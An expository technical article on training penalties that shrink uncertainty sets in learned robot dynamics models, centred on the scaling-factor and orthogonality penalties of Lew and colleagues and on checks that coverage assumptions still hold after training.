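# Regularisers that shrink uncertainty sets in learned dynamics models

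## Why planners use uncertainty sets and what an oversized set costs

A dynamics model is a function that takes a system's current state (for a drone, roughly its position, velocity and tilt) and an action (the thrust of the rotors) and predicts the state a moment later. Engineers can derive one from physics or fit one to recordings of the system in motion, typically with a neural network or a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose predictions come with a standard deviation. A robot with a learned dynamics model can compare the predicted results of different plans before it carries one out.

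The learned function will be wrong somewhere, so engineers who care about safety plan with an uncertainty set, the collection of models, parameters or next states that the planner treats as possible. A plan that is safe for everything in the set is safe in reality if the set contains the truth. But a large set rules out good plans, sometimes all of them. One remedy is a regulariser, a term in the training loss that favours models with a chosen property. Several research groups have designed regularisers that favour models with small uncertainty sets. The recurring difficulty is ensuring that the smaller set still contains the truth.

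### Two sources of uncertainty

A single best-fit model can fail badly even when it fits its data. In *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019) fitted a quadrotor model to 150 noisy data points by ridge regression, a standard form of least squares. They used the model to plan a figure-eight, then had the quadrotor fly it. The quadrotor consistently crashed, and in one crash it was 1.6 m from its planned position at impact. Small one-step errors compound over a plan because each prediction starts from the previous one.

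Some of the error comes from lack of data and some from noise. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by writing the next state as a sum of three terms. The first is the known physics. The second is an unknown function of the state, the action and hidden parameters, such as the mass of a payload, that stay fixed for the whole task. The third is a random disturbance, drawn afresh at every step. Ignorance of the hidden parameters is epistemic uncertainty, which the robot can in principle remove by observing how the payload moves. The spread of the disturbance is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however long the robot observes. A planner has to handle the two differently because a wrong mass distorts every step of the plan in a related way, whereas independent disturbances partly cancel.

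Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic when the inputs or the class of models change. For example, gusts are noise in a drone's dynamics model if the drone has no wind sensor, but adding a sensor makes it possible to learn the effect of wind. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different concepts. The rough division is still useful for planning because engineers can use it to identify which part of an uncertainty set more data could shrink.

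### Planning against every model in the set

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, give a definition that makes the cost of size easy to see. Let $U$ be the uncertainty set, a collection of candidate dynamics $f$. Let $S^T(f)$ be the set of starting states from which the system stays inside a safety region for $T$ steps if $f$ is the true dynamics. Since nobody knows which $f$ is true, the robot may start only from states that are safe under all of them:

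$$S^T = \bigcap_{f \in U} S^T(f)$$

This is an intersection, so adding a model to $U$ can remove safe starting states and can never add one.

Where does $U$ come from? Often it is a confidence set, meaning an uncertainty set that an engineer builds from data so that it contains the truth with at least a stated probability. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a Gaussian process with predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and admit every function $f$ that satisfies

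$$|f_i(z) - \mu_i(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta_i}\,\sigma_i(z)$$

for every state-action pair $z$ and every component $i$ of the state. The scaling factor $\beta$ turns the model's own uncertainty estimate into a radius. (In this formula the multiplier is $\sqrt{\beta}$. Lew and colleagues write the multiplier itself as $\beta$.) Given a known limit on how irregular the true dynamics can be, a theorem supplies a $\beta$ large enough that the set contains the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, through all updates of the model at once.

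The planner must then predict where the robot could go under these models. Lew and colleagues run one sequence of actions through every parameter in the confidence set and every allowed disturbance. The states the system could occupy after $k$ steps form the reachable set for that step, and the sequence of these sets is the reachable tube. A planning problem is feasible if at least one plan satisfies every constraint, which here means that the plan's whole tube avoids obstacles.

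In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a safety filter that works this way. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the filter looks for a plan that starts with a similar action and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. The filter plans one nominal path, but because of model error the true state may lie anywhere in a tube that grows along that path, so the filter tightens the constraints around it. If the filter finds no such plan, the robot follows the rest of its last good one.

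### A gap one metre wide

Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide aims for the middle of a gap 1.0 m wide, which leaves 0.2 m of free space on each side. Suppose also that the robot's real position error never exceeds 0.1 m, but the planner has only the bound that the uncertainty set provides.

| Bound on position error | How far from the middle the plan may aim | Outcome with a real error of up to 0.1 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
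| 0.05 m | 0.15 m | The robot can hit the edge |
| 0.10 m | 0.10 m | The robot just fits |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | The robot fits, with at least 0.05 m to spare |
| 0.25 m | No plan exists | The robot stays where it is |

With the bound of 0.25 m, the robot refuses a passage that it would have made every time. This is over-conservatism, a loss of performance or feasibility because the set is larger than coverage requires. The refusal alone does not prove over-conservatism, because staying put would have been correct if the real error could have reached 0.25 m. The row for 0.05 m shows a set that is too small. The planner approves a path that may aim 0.15 m off centre, and a further 0.1 m of real error puts the robot into the wall.

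A small difference in the one-step error bound can decide whether a robot is allowed through a gap. Suppose the model is wrong by at most $e$ per step, and one step can stretch an existing error by a factor of up to $L$. After $h$ steps the worst-case error is $e(1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1})$, the form of bound used by Prajapat and colleagues. With $L = 1.1$ and ten steps, the sum is about 15.9. A one-step bound of 10 mm therefore grows to 0.16 m, which allows the robot through the gap, while a bound of 16 mm grows to 0.25 m, which is too large.

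An oversized set usually makes a planner too cautious rather than leaving it with no feasible plan. In an illustration by Prajapat and colleagues, a drone plans paths well clear of obstacles while its model is poor, and flies closer to the best route as it learns. But as Lew and colleagues observe, learning-based MPC commonly requires the first planning problem to be feasible, so a robot that starts with too large a set may never begin.

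### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is how often the set contains the truth. Depending on what the planner needs, the truth may be the next state or the whole trajectory, which is much harder to keep inside the tube. If each of 20 steps had 95% coverage and misses were independent, all 20 would hold only about 36% of the time. Lew and colleagues therefore specify one probability that all constraints hold at all times.

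Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed coverage. Weather forecasters developed this idea before roboticists used it. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) call a forecast calibrated if events with a declared probability $p$ occur with relative frequency $p$. Sharpness is how small the set is, whatever its coverage, so a single point is as sharp as possible even though it nearly always misses the true value.

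*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. It uses a simulation to show why calibration alone is too weak a test. Each day's weather follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where $\mu$ is drawn daily from a standard normal distribution. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and forecasts that day's distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass the usual calibration check, but the ideal forecaster's 90% interval is about 3.3 units long and the climatological one is about 4.7. The climatological interval is longer only because that forecaster ignores $\mu$. Similarly, if a dynamics model gives every payload the same wide band, a better model could narrow the band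 with no loss of coverage.

Sharpness on its own is even easier to get wrong, because one can make a set sharper without checking it against observations. Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and observations, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only.

A planner loses its safety guarantee when coverage falls below the stated level, and performs worse when coverage exceeds it. Robust planners therefore require coverage of at least the stated level rather than exact calibration, and the forecasting principle becomes a search for the smallest set that meets this requirement.

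### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of a prediction set from errors on held-out data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the split version step by step. An engineer fits the model on one part of the data and keeps $n$ other points for calibration. Each calibration point gets a score, such as the absolute error, that is larger for worse predictions. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept. The prediction set for a new input contains every outcome whose score is no larger than this threshold. With absolute error as the score, 99 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest error,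 and the set is the prediction plus or minus that error. It contains the true outcome with probability at least 90% and, if there are no ties, at most 91%. This guarantee holds for any model, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that a poor model will get a large set, potentially an infinite one. The proof needs the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, which means that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, 2023). The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

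This assumption is hard to satisfy in robotics because successive states on one trajectory depend on each other, and a new plan can take the robot to places the calibration data never reached. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that, in practice, the calibration scores have to represent the scores that occur in deployment.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If a robot spends 95% of its time in open space with 92% coverage and 5% near gaps with 52% coverage, its overall coverage is 90%, but the low coverage near gaps puts it in danger where precision matters. As *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains, no method can guarantee the stated coverage in each situation without assumptions about the data distribution.

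### Getting a smaller set

An engineer whose uncertainty set is too large can gather more data. In the noise-free setting of Ahmadi and colleagues, each observed trajectory eliminates the candidate models inconsistent with it, so the uncertainty set never grows and the set of safe starting states never shrinks. For a linear system with $n$ state variables and one-step safety, their algorithm either recovers the true dynamics from at most $n$ safe trajectories or proves that safe learning is impossible. Data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, and more of the same data may not remove all the epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution helps, but one sample from outside it resolves the uncertainty. A car driven only at low speed is a plausible example, since its data may contain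 very little information about how its tyres grip at high speed.

A tighter mathematical analysis can shrink the set without changing the data or the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid bounds based on a stretching factor, like the one in the gap example, because these can become prohibitively large. Ahmadi and colleagues compute the safe starting states exactly for linear systems over one or two steps, where earlier methods gave conservative approximations. Setting a smaller scaling factor by hand also shrinks the set, but the proof no longer applies to it. According to Lew and colleagues, researchers do this in experiments with Gaussian processes because the proven bounds are generally too loose.

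The remaining option is to train the model differently. Singh and colleagues showed with a quadrotor that this can help, although their method builds no uncertainty set. They trained a second model on the same 150 data points, under the constraint that some feedback controller must be able to keep the learned system on its planned path. With this model the quadrotor grazed the floor once and kept flying. The constraint helped because it added true information about quadrotors. Other regularisers act on the set directly. Lew and colleagues penalise a quantity that controls the scaling factor, and other methods penalise the width of the predicted reachable tube.

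A direct penalty on the size of an uncertainty set can make a model overconfident without improving its predictions. Suppose a model's prediction errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, and further training cannot reduce them. The model also outputs an estimate $\sigma$ of $s$. The usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood, is on average $\log \sigma + s^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, which is smallest at $\sigma = s$. Adding a penalty $\lambda \log \sigma$ to favour small sets moves the minimum to $\sigma = s/\sqrt{1+\lambda}$. A nominal 95% interval then has about 83% coverage with $\lambda = 1$ and about 67% with $\lambda = 3$. The average prediction error on test data does not change, and the planner finds more feasible plans, so the penalty appears to help unless someone also measures how often the truth falls outside the set.

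Something other than the penalty therefore has to enforce coverage. Lew and colleagues claim safety for their regularised models only if, after training, the model can still represent the true dynamics and its initial uncertainty is still wide enough to contain the true parameters at the stated rate. They propose checking both conditions on validation data before deploying the robot, and correcting a miscalibrated model with methods such as temperature scaling, which rescales its uncertainty estimates after training.

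## A penalty on the scaling factor of a confidence set

Lew and colleagues designed one of their two training penalties to shrink confidence sets. It acts on the scaling factor $\beta$, which sets the radius of the set. They take a formula for $\beta$ that holds for one kind of learned model, ALPaCA, and penalise an upper bound on the part of it that makes $\beta$ large early on.

### The ALPaCA model

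A robot that picks up an unknown payload has to learn its new dynamics from a few seconds of motion. Meta-learning trains a model on many related systems so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. It suits this problem because payloads differ in only a few respects. *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) introduced ALPaCA (Adaptive Learning for Probabilistic Connectionist Architectures) as an alternative to standard Gaussian process regression. The standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and its usual settings give engineers few ways to express what they know about a robot.

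ALPaCA is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. Lew and colleagues use it for the part of the dynamics that known physics leaves out. For each component of the state, it predicts

$$\hat g(x,u) = \theta^\top \phi(x,u)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features that the network computes from the state $x$ and action $u$, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The network stays fixed after training, and only the weights change while the robot operates. For example, if a robot floats without friction and pushes in a straight line, its velocity changes by the force times the duration divided by the mass. With force times duration as a feature, the correct weight is one over the mass, so the robot can learn about its payload by estimating a single number.

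Before the robot moves, the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean $\bar\theta_0$ and covariance $\sigma^2 \Lambda_0^{-1}$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Lambda_0$ is a precision matrix, so larger values in $\Lambda_0$ mean a narrower prior. After $t$ observed steps, let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the features at those steps, and let $G$ be the list of observed outcomes minus the predictions of the known physics. Bayesian linear regression then gives

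$$\Lambda_t = \Phi^\top\Phi + \Lambda_0, \qquad \bar\theta_t = \Lambda_t^{-1}\left(\Phi^\top G + \Lambda_0\bar\theta_0\right)$$

The variance of the next prediction is $\sigma^2(1 + \phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi)$. The 1 is the aleatoric part, and $\phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi$ is the epistemic part, which shrinks as $\Lambda_t$ grows.

Training uses many datasets, each recorded from a different system. In each round, Harrison and colleagues draw some datasets and a random cut-off $t$ for each. They update the weights on the first $t$ points with the formulas above and score the prediction of point $t+1$. For one output $y$, the loss is

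$$\log\left(1+\phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi\right) + \frac{(y-\bar\theta_t^\top\phi)^2}{\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi\right)}$$

The logarithm penalises wide predictions, and the fraction penalises errors heavily when the predicted variance is small. Gradient descent adjusts the network and the prior together, so it favours features that help the whole model predict well after an update. Random cut-offs matter because a robot needs a sensible uncertainty estimate both before it has any data and later. Lew and colleagues use the same likelihood but sum it over every step of every training trajectory.

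Harrison and colleagues treat the noise level as known, whereas *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019) fits the noise covariance as part of meta-learning. This choice affects safety because $\beta$ is proportional to $\sigma$, so an estimate of $\sigma$ that is 20% too low makes $\beta$ 20% too small.

### Two assumptions about the trained model

The guarantee of Lew and colleagues depends on their assumption A2, that every possible system has true weights $\theta^*$ on the features $\phi(x,u)$ for which $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,u)$ equals the unknown dynamics at every allowed state and action. Force alone would be an inadequate feature for the floating robot if its payload sat off centre. In the equations of motion that they simulate, a push would then turn the robot, and the rotation would affect its velocity in a way that no weight on the force can reproduce.

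If the features can represent the true dynamics only to within an error $\Delta$, the confidence set has to be larger. In an appendix, Lew and colleagues derive the correction for a closely related linear model, where it increases the radius by at most $\sqrt{t}\,\Delta$ after $t$ steps. Random noise averages out over many observations, but a misfit can bias the estimate in the same direction every time. A set with this correction therefore stops shrinking at a width that depends on $\Delta$, however much data the robot collects.

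Assumption A3 is about the width of the prior. Write $\|v\|_\Lambda^2$ for $v^\top\Lambda v$, a squared distance that counts more in directions where the precision is high. Let $\delta$ be the total failure probability that the user accepts, $n$ the number of state components, and $\delta_i = \delta/(2n)$. A3 requires

$$P\left(\|\theta^* - \bar\theta_0\|^2_{\Lambda_0} \le \sigma^2\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)\right) \ge 1-\delta_i$$

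where $\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $1-\delta_i$. The inequality inside the brackets describes an ellipsoid to which the prior itself assigns probability $1-\delta_i$. The true weights must fall inside this ellipsoid for at least that share of systems.

As Lew and colleagues point out, A3 is weaker than calibration because it concerns only one probability level. It also sets only a minimum, so a prior that is far too wide satisfies it. The probability in A3 is taken over systems drawn from the training distribution, so a prior could satisfy A3 and still exclude the heaviest payloads every time if they are rare. A3 also gives no guarantee for a payload unlike any in training.

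### Theorem 1 and the two terms of beta

Given A2, A3 and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, Theorem 1 of Lew and colleagues defines the confidence set after $t$ steps as all weights $\theta$ with $\|\theta-\bar\theta_t\|_{\Lambda_t} \le \beta_t$, where

$$\beta_t = \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\log\left(\frac{1}{\delta_i}\frac{\det(\Lambda_t)^{1/2}}{\det(\Lambda_0)^{1/2}}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\,\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)}\right)$$

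and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With probability at least $1-2\delta_i$, the set contains the true weights at every step at once. Across all $n$ components, the probability of any failure is at most $\delta$. A robot needs a guarantee for every step at once because it does not know in advance how long its task will take.

The two terms correspond to the two reasons why the estimate can be wrong. Substituting the true dynamics into the update formula gives

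$$\bar\theta_t - \theta^* = \Lambda_t^{-1}\Phi^\top\varepsilon - \Lambda_t^{-1}\Lambda_0(\theta^*-\bar\theta_0)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the list of disturbances. The part with $\varepsilon$ is error from noisy observations. To bound it, Lew and colleagues use a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved for linear bandits, a family of sequential decision problems. This yields the noise term of $\beta$, the one with the determinants. The determinant ratio starts at 1 and increases as the robot gathers information, but only its logarithm enters $\beta$, so the noise term grows slowly.

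The other part of the error comes from starting at $\bar\theta_0$ when the truth is $\theta^*$, and it yields the prior term of $\beta$. A3 limits the squared distance between them, measured with $\Lambda_0$, to $\sigma^2\chi^2_d(1-\delta_i)$, so the chi-squared quantile appears under the square root. Because the confidence set uses $\Lambda_t$ instead, Lew and colleagues convert between the two distances with a worst-case inequality, which introduces the eigenvalue ratio $\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)/\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)$.

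The prior term can be much larger than the noise term. The spacecraft simulation has 6 state components and 32 features, and the main setting of $\delta$ is 0.1. Before any data is collected, the noise term is about $3.1\sigma$. The prior term is about $7.4\sigma$ if the eigenvalue ratio is 1, and about $37\sigma$ if the ratio is 25.

### An example with two features

With two features, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta_i = 0.05$, the quantile $\chi^2_2(0.95)$ is 5.99. Before any data, $2\log(1/\delta_i)$ is also 5.99, and the square root of 5.99 is 2.45.

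If the prior precision $\Lambda_0$ is the identity matrix, the eigenvalue ratio is 1 and $\beta_0 = 0.1 \times (2.45 + 2.45) \approx 0.49$. If instead $\Lambda_0 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.04)$, the second weight has a standard deviation five times that of the first. The eigenvalue ratio is $1/0.04 = 25$ and its square root is 5, so $\beta_0 = 0.1 \times (2.45 + 5 \times 2.45) \approx 1.47$.

The size of the set depends on the precision matrix as well as on $\beta$. Along an eigenvector of $\Lambda_t$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the set extends $\beta_t/\sqrt{\lambda}$ on either side of the estimate. Suppose the robot then collects observations for which $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is 100 times the identity.

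| Quantity | $\Lambda_0$ = identity | $\Lambda_0$ = diag(1, 0.04) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta$ before any data | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| Half-width for the first weight | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| Half-width for the second weight | 0.49 | 7.34 |
| $\beta$ after the observations | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Half-width for either weight afterwards | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A badly proportioned prior therefore does harm at the start, when the confidence set may be too large for the robot to find a feasible plan, but does little harm later. Lew and colleagues likewise observed that their bounds were most conservative early on, when the eigenvalue ratio dominates $\beta$.

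The uneven prior may be unnecessary even if the second weight does vary that much between systems. Multiplying the second feature by 5 and dividing its weight by 5 leaves every prediction and predicted variance the same, but the rescaled weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, like the first, and $\Lambda_0$ becomes the identity. The formula then gives $\beta_0 = 0.49$ instead of 1.47, so the set of dynamics that the planner must consider is a third as wide in every direction, and A3 holds exactly as often as before.

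This is the best case for a penalty on $\beta$. Lew and colleagues argue that, with expressive features, many combinations of network and prior satisfy A2 and A3, and that training should prefer one with a low $\beta$. Their version of ALPaCA gives each state component its own final weight matrix, partly so that training can rescale features in this way.

### From the eigenvalue ratio to a trace penalty

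The derivation starts by rewriting the eigenvalue ratio in terms of inverse matrices, since the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is one over the smallest eigenvalue of its inverse:

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_t^{-1})}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_0^{-1})}$$

Next comes a condition, $\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)\le 1$, which Lew and colleagues note that one can enforce by rescaling the features. Under this cap, $\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_0^{-1})$ is at least 1. Dividing by a number that is at least 1 never gives more than multiplying by it, and the smallest eigenvalue never exceeds the largest, so

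$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_t^{-1})}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_0^{-1})} \le \lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_t^{-1})\,\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_0^{-1}) \le \lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_t^{-1})\,\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0^{-1})$$

The last step replaces eigenvalues with traces, which are simpler to differentiate. For a precision matrix, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda^{-\top}\Lambda^{-1})$ is the sum of $1/\lambda^2$ over all its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda^{-1}$ contributes one term of this sum, so it is at most the square root of the trace. The eigenvalue ratio is therefore at most the square root of a product of two traces. Lew and colleagues drop the square root and add the product to the training loss:

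$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \alpha_{\mathrm{reg}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Lambda_{i,T}^{-\top}\Lambda_{i,T}^{-1}\right)\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Lambda_{i,0}^{-\top}\Lambda_{i,0}^{-1}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the training trajectories, $i$ runs over the state components, and $\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. They choose $\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$ with a validation dataset. The penalty takes little computation because their implementation already stores the inverses of the precision matrices. It omits the determinant ratio because penalising it too brought no improvement in their experiments.

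The bound is loose. For the prior $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.04)$ without data, the true eigenvalue ratio is 25, but each trace is $1 + 625 = 626$, so the bound is 626 and the penalty is about $392{,}000\,\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$. For the identity prior, the penalty is $4\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$. The bound also does not always fall when $\beta$ falls. If it did, it could still guide training well despite being loose.

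### The companion penalty for orthogonal features

The other penalty of Lew and colleagues supports A2. A model can represent only those dynamics that are weighted sums of its features, so two features that duplicate each other waste capacity. Their remedy pushes the network's weight matrices $W^\ell_i$ towards orthogonality:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \alpha_{\perp} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1} \left\| I - W_i^{\ell\top}W_i^\ell \right\|_F^2$$

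The sum over $\ell$ runs through the network's $L$ hidden layers and its final matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Lew and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on deep networks, which found that it improves generalisation. In previous work with Banerjee and Furlong on rovers and terrain, two of them, Harrison and Pavone, had proposed a different orthogonality penalty for ALPaCA to make the model easier to interpret.

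Duplicate features can also keep $\beta$ large. Suppose the two features in the example are identical and $\Lambda_0$ is the identity. The data determine only the sum of the two weights. The precision for their difference stays at 1 however long the robot observes, so the eigenvalue ratio also stays at 1, whereas it fell to 1/101 with the example's distinct features. Orthogonal matrices make duplication less likely but do not rule it out, because the network applies a nonlinear function between layers and the robot may visit only states where two features are equal.

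### What the trace penalty rewards

The following checks use only the formulas of Lew and colleagues but go beyond their analysis. They concern how an optimiser can lower the trace penalty and whether doing so improves the confidence set.

A uniform rescaling, which multiplies all features by $c$ and divides all weights by $c$, leaves predictions unchanged and increases both precision matrices by a factor of $c^2$. The eigenvalue and determinant ratios do not change, so neither does $\beta$. But each trace shrinks by a factor of $c^4$, so the penalty shrinks by a factor of $c^8$. Doubling the features therefore reduces the penalty 256-fold with no effect on the confidence set.

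The cap on $\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)$ rules this out, since the rescaling also multiplies that eigenvalue by $c^2$. Without the cap, the optimiser can easily satisfy the penalty by rescaling, with no real improvement. The orthogonality penalty partly prevents this because it penalises inflated weight matrices. However, it can also discourage the useful change in the example, in which only one feature grew by a factor of 5.

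A more serious problem appears when the prior is equally wide in every direction. Let $\Lambda_0 = aI$, where $I$ is the identity. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\Lambda_0$ are both $a$, so before any data the ratio is 1 and $\beta$ is the same for every $a$. The penalty still falls as $a$ rises, so it favours a narrower prior.

Suppose that $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta_i = 0.05$, as before, and that the true weights vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct value of $a$ is then 0.25. Suppose also that each training trajectory adds the identity matrix to the precision.

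| Quantity | $a = 0.25$ (correct) | $a = 1$ (too narrow) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace penalty, with $\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}} = 1$ | 41 | 1 |
| $\beta$ before any data | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Half-width of the set before any data | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Share of systems inside the ellipsoid of A3 | 95% | 53% |
| Eigenvalue ratio after the trajectory | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ after the trajectory | 0.41 | 0.44 |

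Moving to the narrower prior cuts the penalty by a factor of 41, even though $\beta$ does not fall before the data are observed and rises afterwards. The initial set halves in width only because the model now assumes that payloads vary less than they actually do. A3 requires 95% of systems to lie inside the ellipsoid, but only 53% do.

An engineer could easily miss this failure, because a test of only the initial confidence set's coverage would pass a model that violates A3. The formula for $\beta$ allows for observation noise even before the robot has observed anything, so the initial set is twice as wide as the ellipsoid of A3. With $a = 1$, that extra width happens to make the set contain the true weights of 95% of systems, more than the 90% that Theorem 1 guarantees.

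The likelihood in the training loss counteracts this narrowing, because a prior that is too narrow predicts badly on systems with unusual weights. How far the prior narrows depends on $\alpha_{\mathrm{reg}}$. It also depends on the amount of training data, because the likelihood is summed over all training systems, while the penalty, as written, appears only once.

Much of this conflict comes from an avoidable step in the derivation, which multiplies the bound by an eigenvalue of $\Lambda_0^{-1}$. Under the cap, $1/\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_0^{-1})$ is at most 1, so the eigenvalue ratio is already at most $\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_t^{-1})$. The extra factor loosens this bound and introduces the trace that directly penalises a wide prior. The product $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda_0)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda_T^{-1})$ would also bound the ratio, without needing the cap. Uniform rescaling leaves this product unchanged,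 and for $\Lambda_0 = aI$ it never decreases as $a$ grows. Experiments would be needed to show whether it trains good models.

One can even remove the large ratios without any penalty. The matrix $\Lambda_t$ equals $\Lambda_0$ plus $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which cannot reduce the precision in any direction. It follows that

$$\|\Lambda_0(\theta^*-\bar\theta_0)\|_{\Lambda_t^{-1}} \le \|\theta^*-\bar\theta_0\|_{\Lambda_0}$$

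The left side is the prior's contribution to the error, and A3 already limits the right side. The proof of Theorem 1 therefore still works with the eigenvalue ratio capped at 1. This cap gives the prior $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.04)$ an initial $\beta$ of 0.49, with no retraining and no loss of coverage.

So when the penalty lowers an eigenvalue ratio from 25 to 1, it shrinks the set legitimately, but it does this by compensating for a loose inequality and adds no information about the robot. When the penalty narrows the prior, the smaller set is legitimate only if the prior was wider than A3 required.

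### Checking the assumptions after training

Lew and colleagues claim safety for a regularised model only if it still meets A2 and A3. Theorem 1 holds for any model that meets both, regardless of the training method, so safety depends entirely on checking A2 and A3 with validation data.

To check A3 directly, an engineer could record enough data from systems left out of training to determine each system's weights accurately, then count how often those weights fall inside the prior's ellipsoid. The sample size is the number of systems rather than time steps, because the hidden parameters stay fixed throughout a trajectory. With $\delta = 0.1$ and six state components, $\delta_i$ is about 0.0083, so A3 allows about one failure in 120 systems. Showing this for one component with 95% confidence would require at least 358 held-out systems with no failures. That is easy in simulation but would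 be a large experiment with real payloads.

If the check fails, the engineer can apply temperature scaling to the prior by dividing $\Lambda_0$ by a constant. In the example with $a = 1$, dividing by 4 restores the correct prior and the 95% coverage. Scaling preserves the prior's proportions, so a model keeps any gain from a better eigenvalue ratio and loses only the unjustified narrowing. However, if the prior is too narrow for one weight, temperature scaling has to widen it for all of them. It also cannot repair features that violate A2.

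Lew and colleagues consider likelihood training well suited to producing models that meet A2 and A3. Some evidence suggests that engineers should not assume this, even without a penalty. Yuan and Doan (2024), in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, trained a Gaussian process prior by likelihood alone on 2,000 random functions. They chose functions that the model matched poorly. For example, each function had a trend that the model's constant mean and simple kernel could not represent. On new functions, the nominal 90% intervals contained the truth 63% of the time before any data and 71% of the time after 20 observations.

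This was a deliberately hard case for a model with very few adjustable settings, and ALPaCA's neural features should fit far better. But it shows that likelihood training can produce a prior that is much too narrow when a condition like A2 fails. A penalty that favours narrow priors would make this worse.

Yuan and Doan address the problem during training. Their method, Trust-Bayes, minimises the same loss but requires a lower bound on coverage to reach the target. The bound is computed from held-out points in each training dataset. In the same test, its intervals contained the truth 99.6% of the time before the data and 99.9% afterwards. Its mean squared error was 91, compared with 125 for likelihood alone. Part of the excess coverage comes from the safety margin in the bound. With 2,000 functions and 100 evaluation points for each, measured coverage must be about 95% for the bound to reach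 90%. The rest is the kind of over-conservatism that Lew and colleagues wanted to reduce.

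## What the scaling-factor penalty did in experiments

Lew and colleagues tried their regularised models in two simulations and on a physical robot. They compared results with and without the scaling-factor penalty only once, on a simulated spacecraft. With the penalty, the spacecraft reached its goal sooner and still succeeded as often as their theorem requires. They did not measure how often the smaller confidence sets contained the true dynamics, so the comparison cannot show whether the penalty gave the prior better proportions or made the model overconfident.

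### Exploring until a safe plan exists

All these tests use a planning algorithm that Lew and colleagues call SEELS (Sequential Exploration and Exploitation for Learning Safely). The robot starts in a safe set, a region of states where a simple controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever its payload. SEELS first searches for a sequence of actions whose whole reachable tube avoids obstacles and ends in the goal region. If it finds one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, SEELS searches for an exploratory sequence whose tube avoids obstacles and ends in the safe set. The robot carries that out, updates its model with the new data, and plans again.

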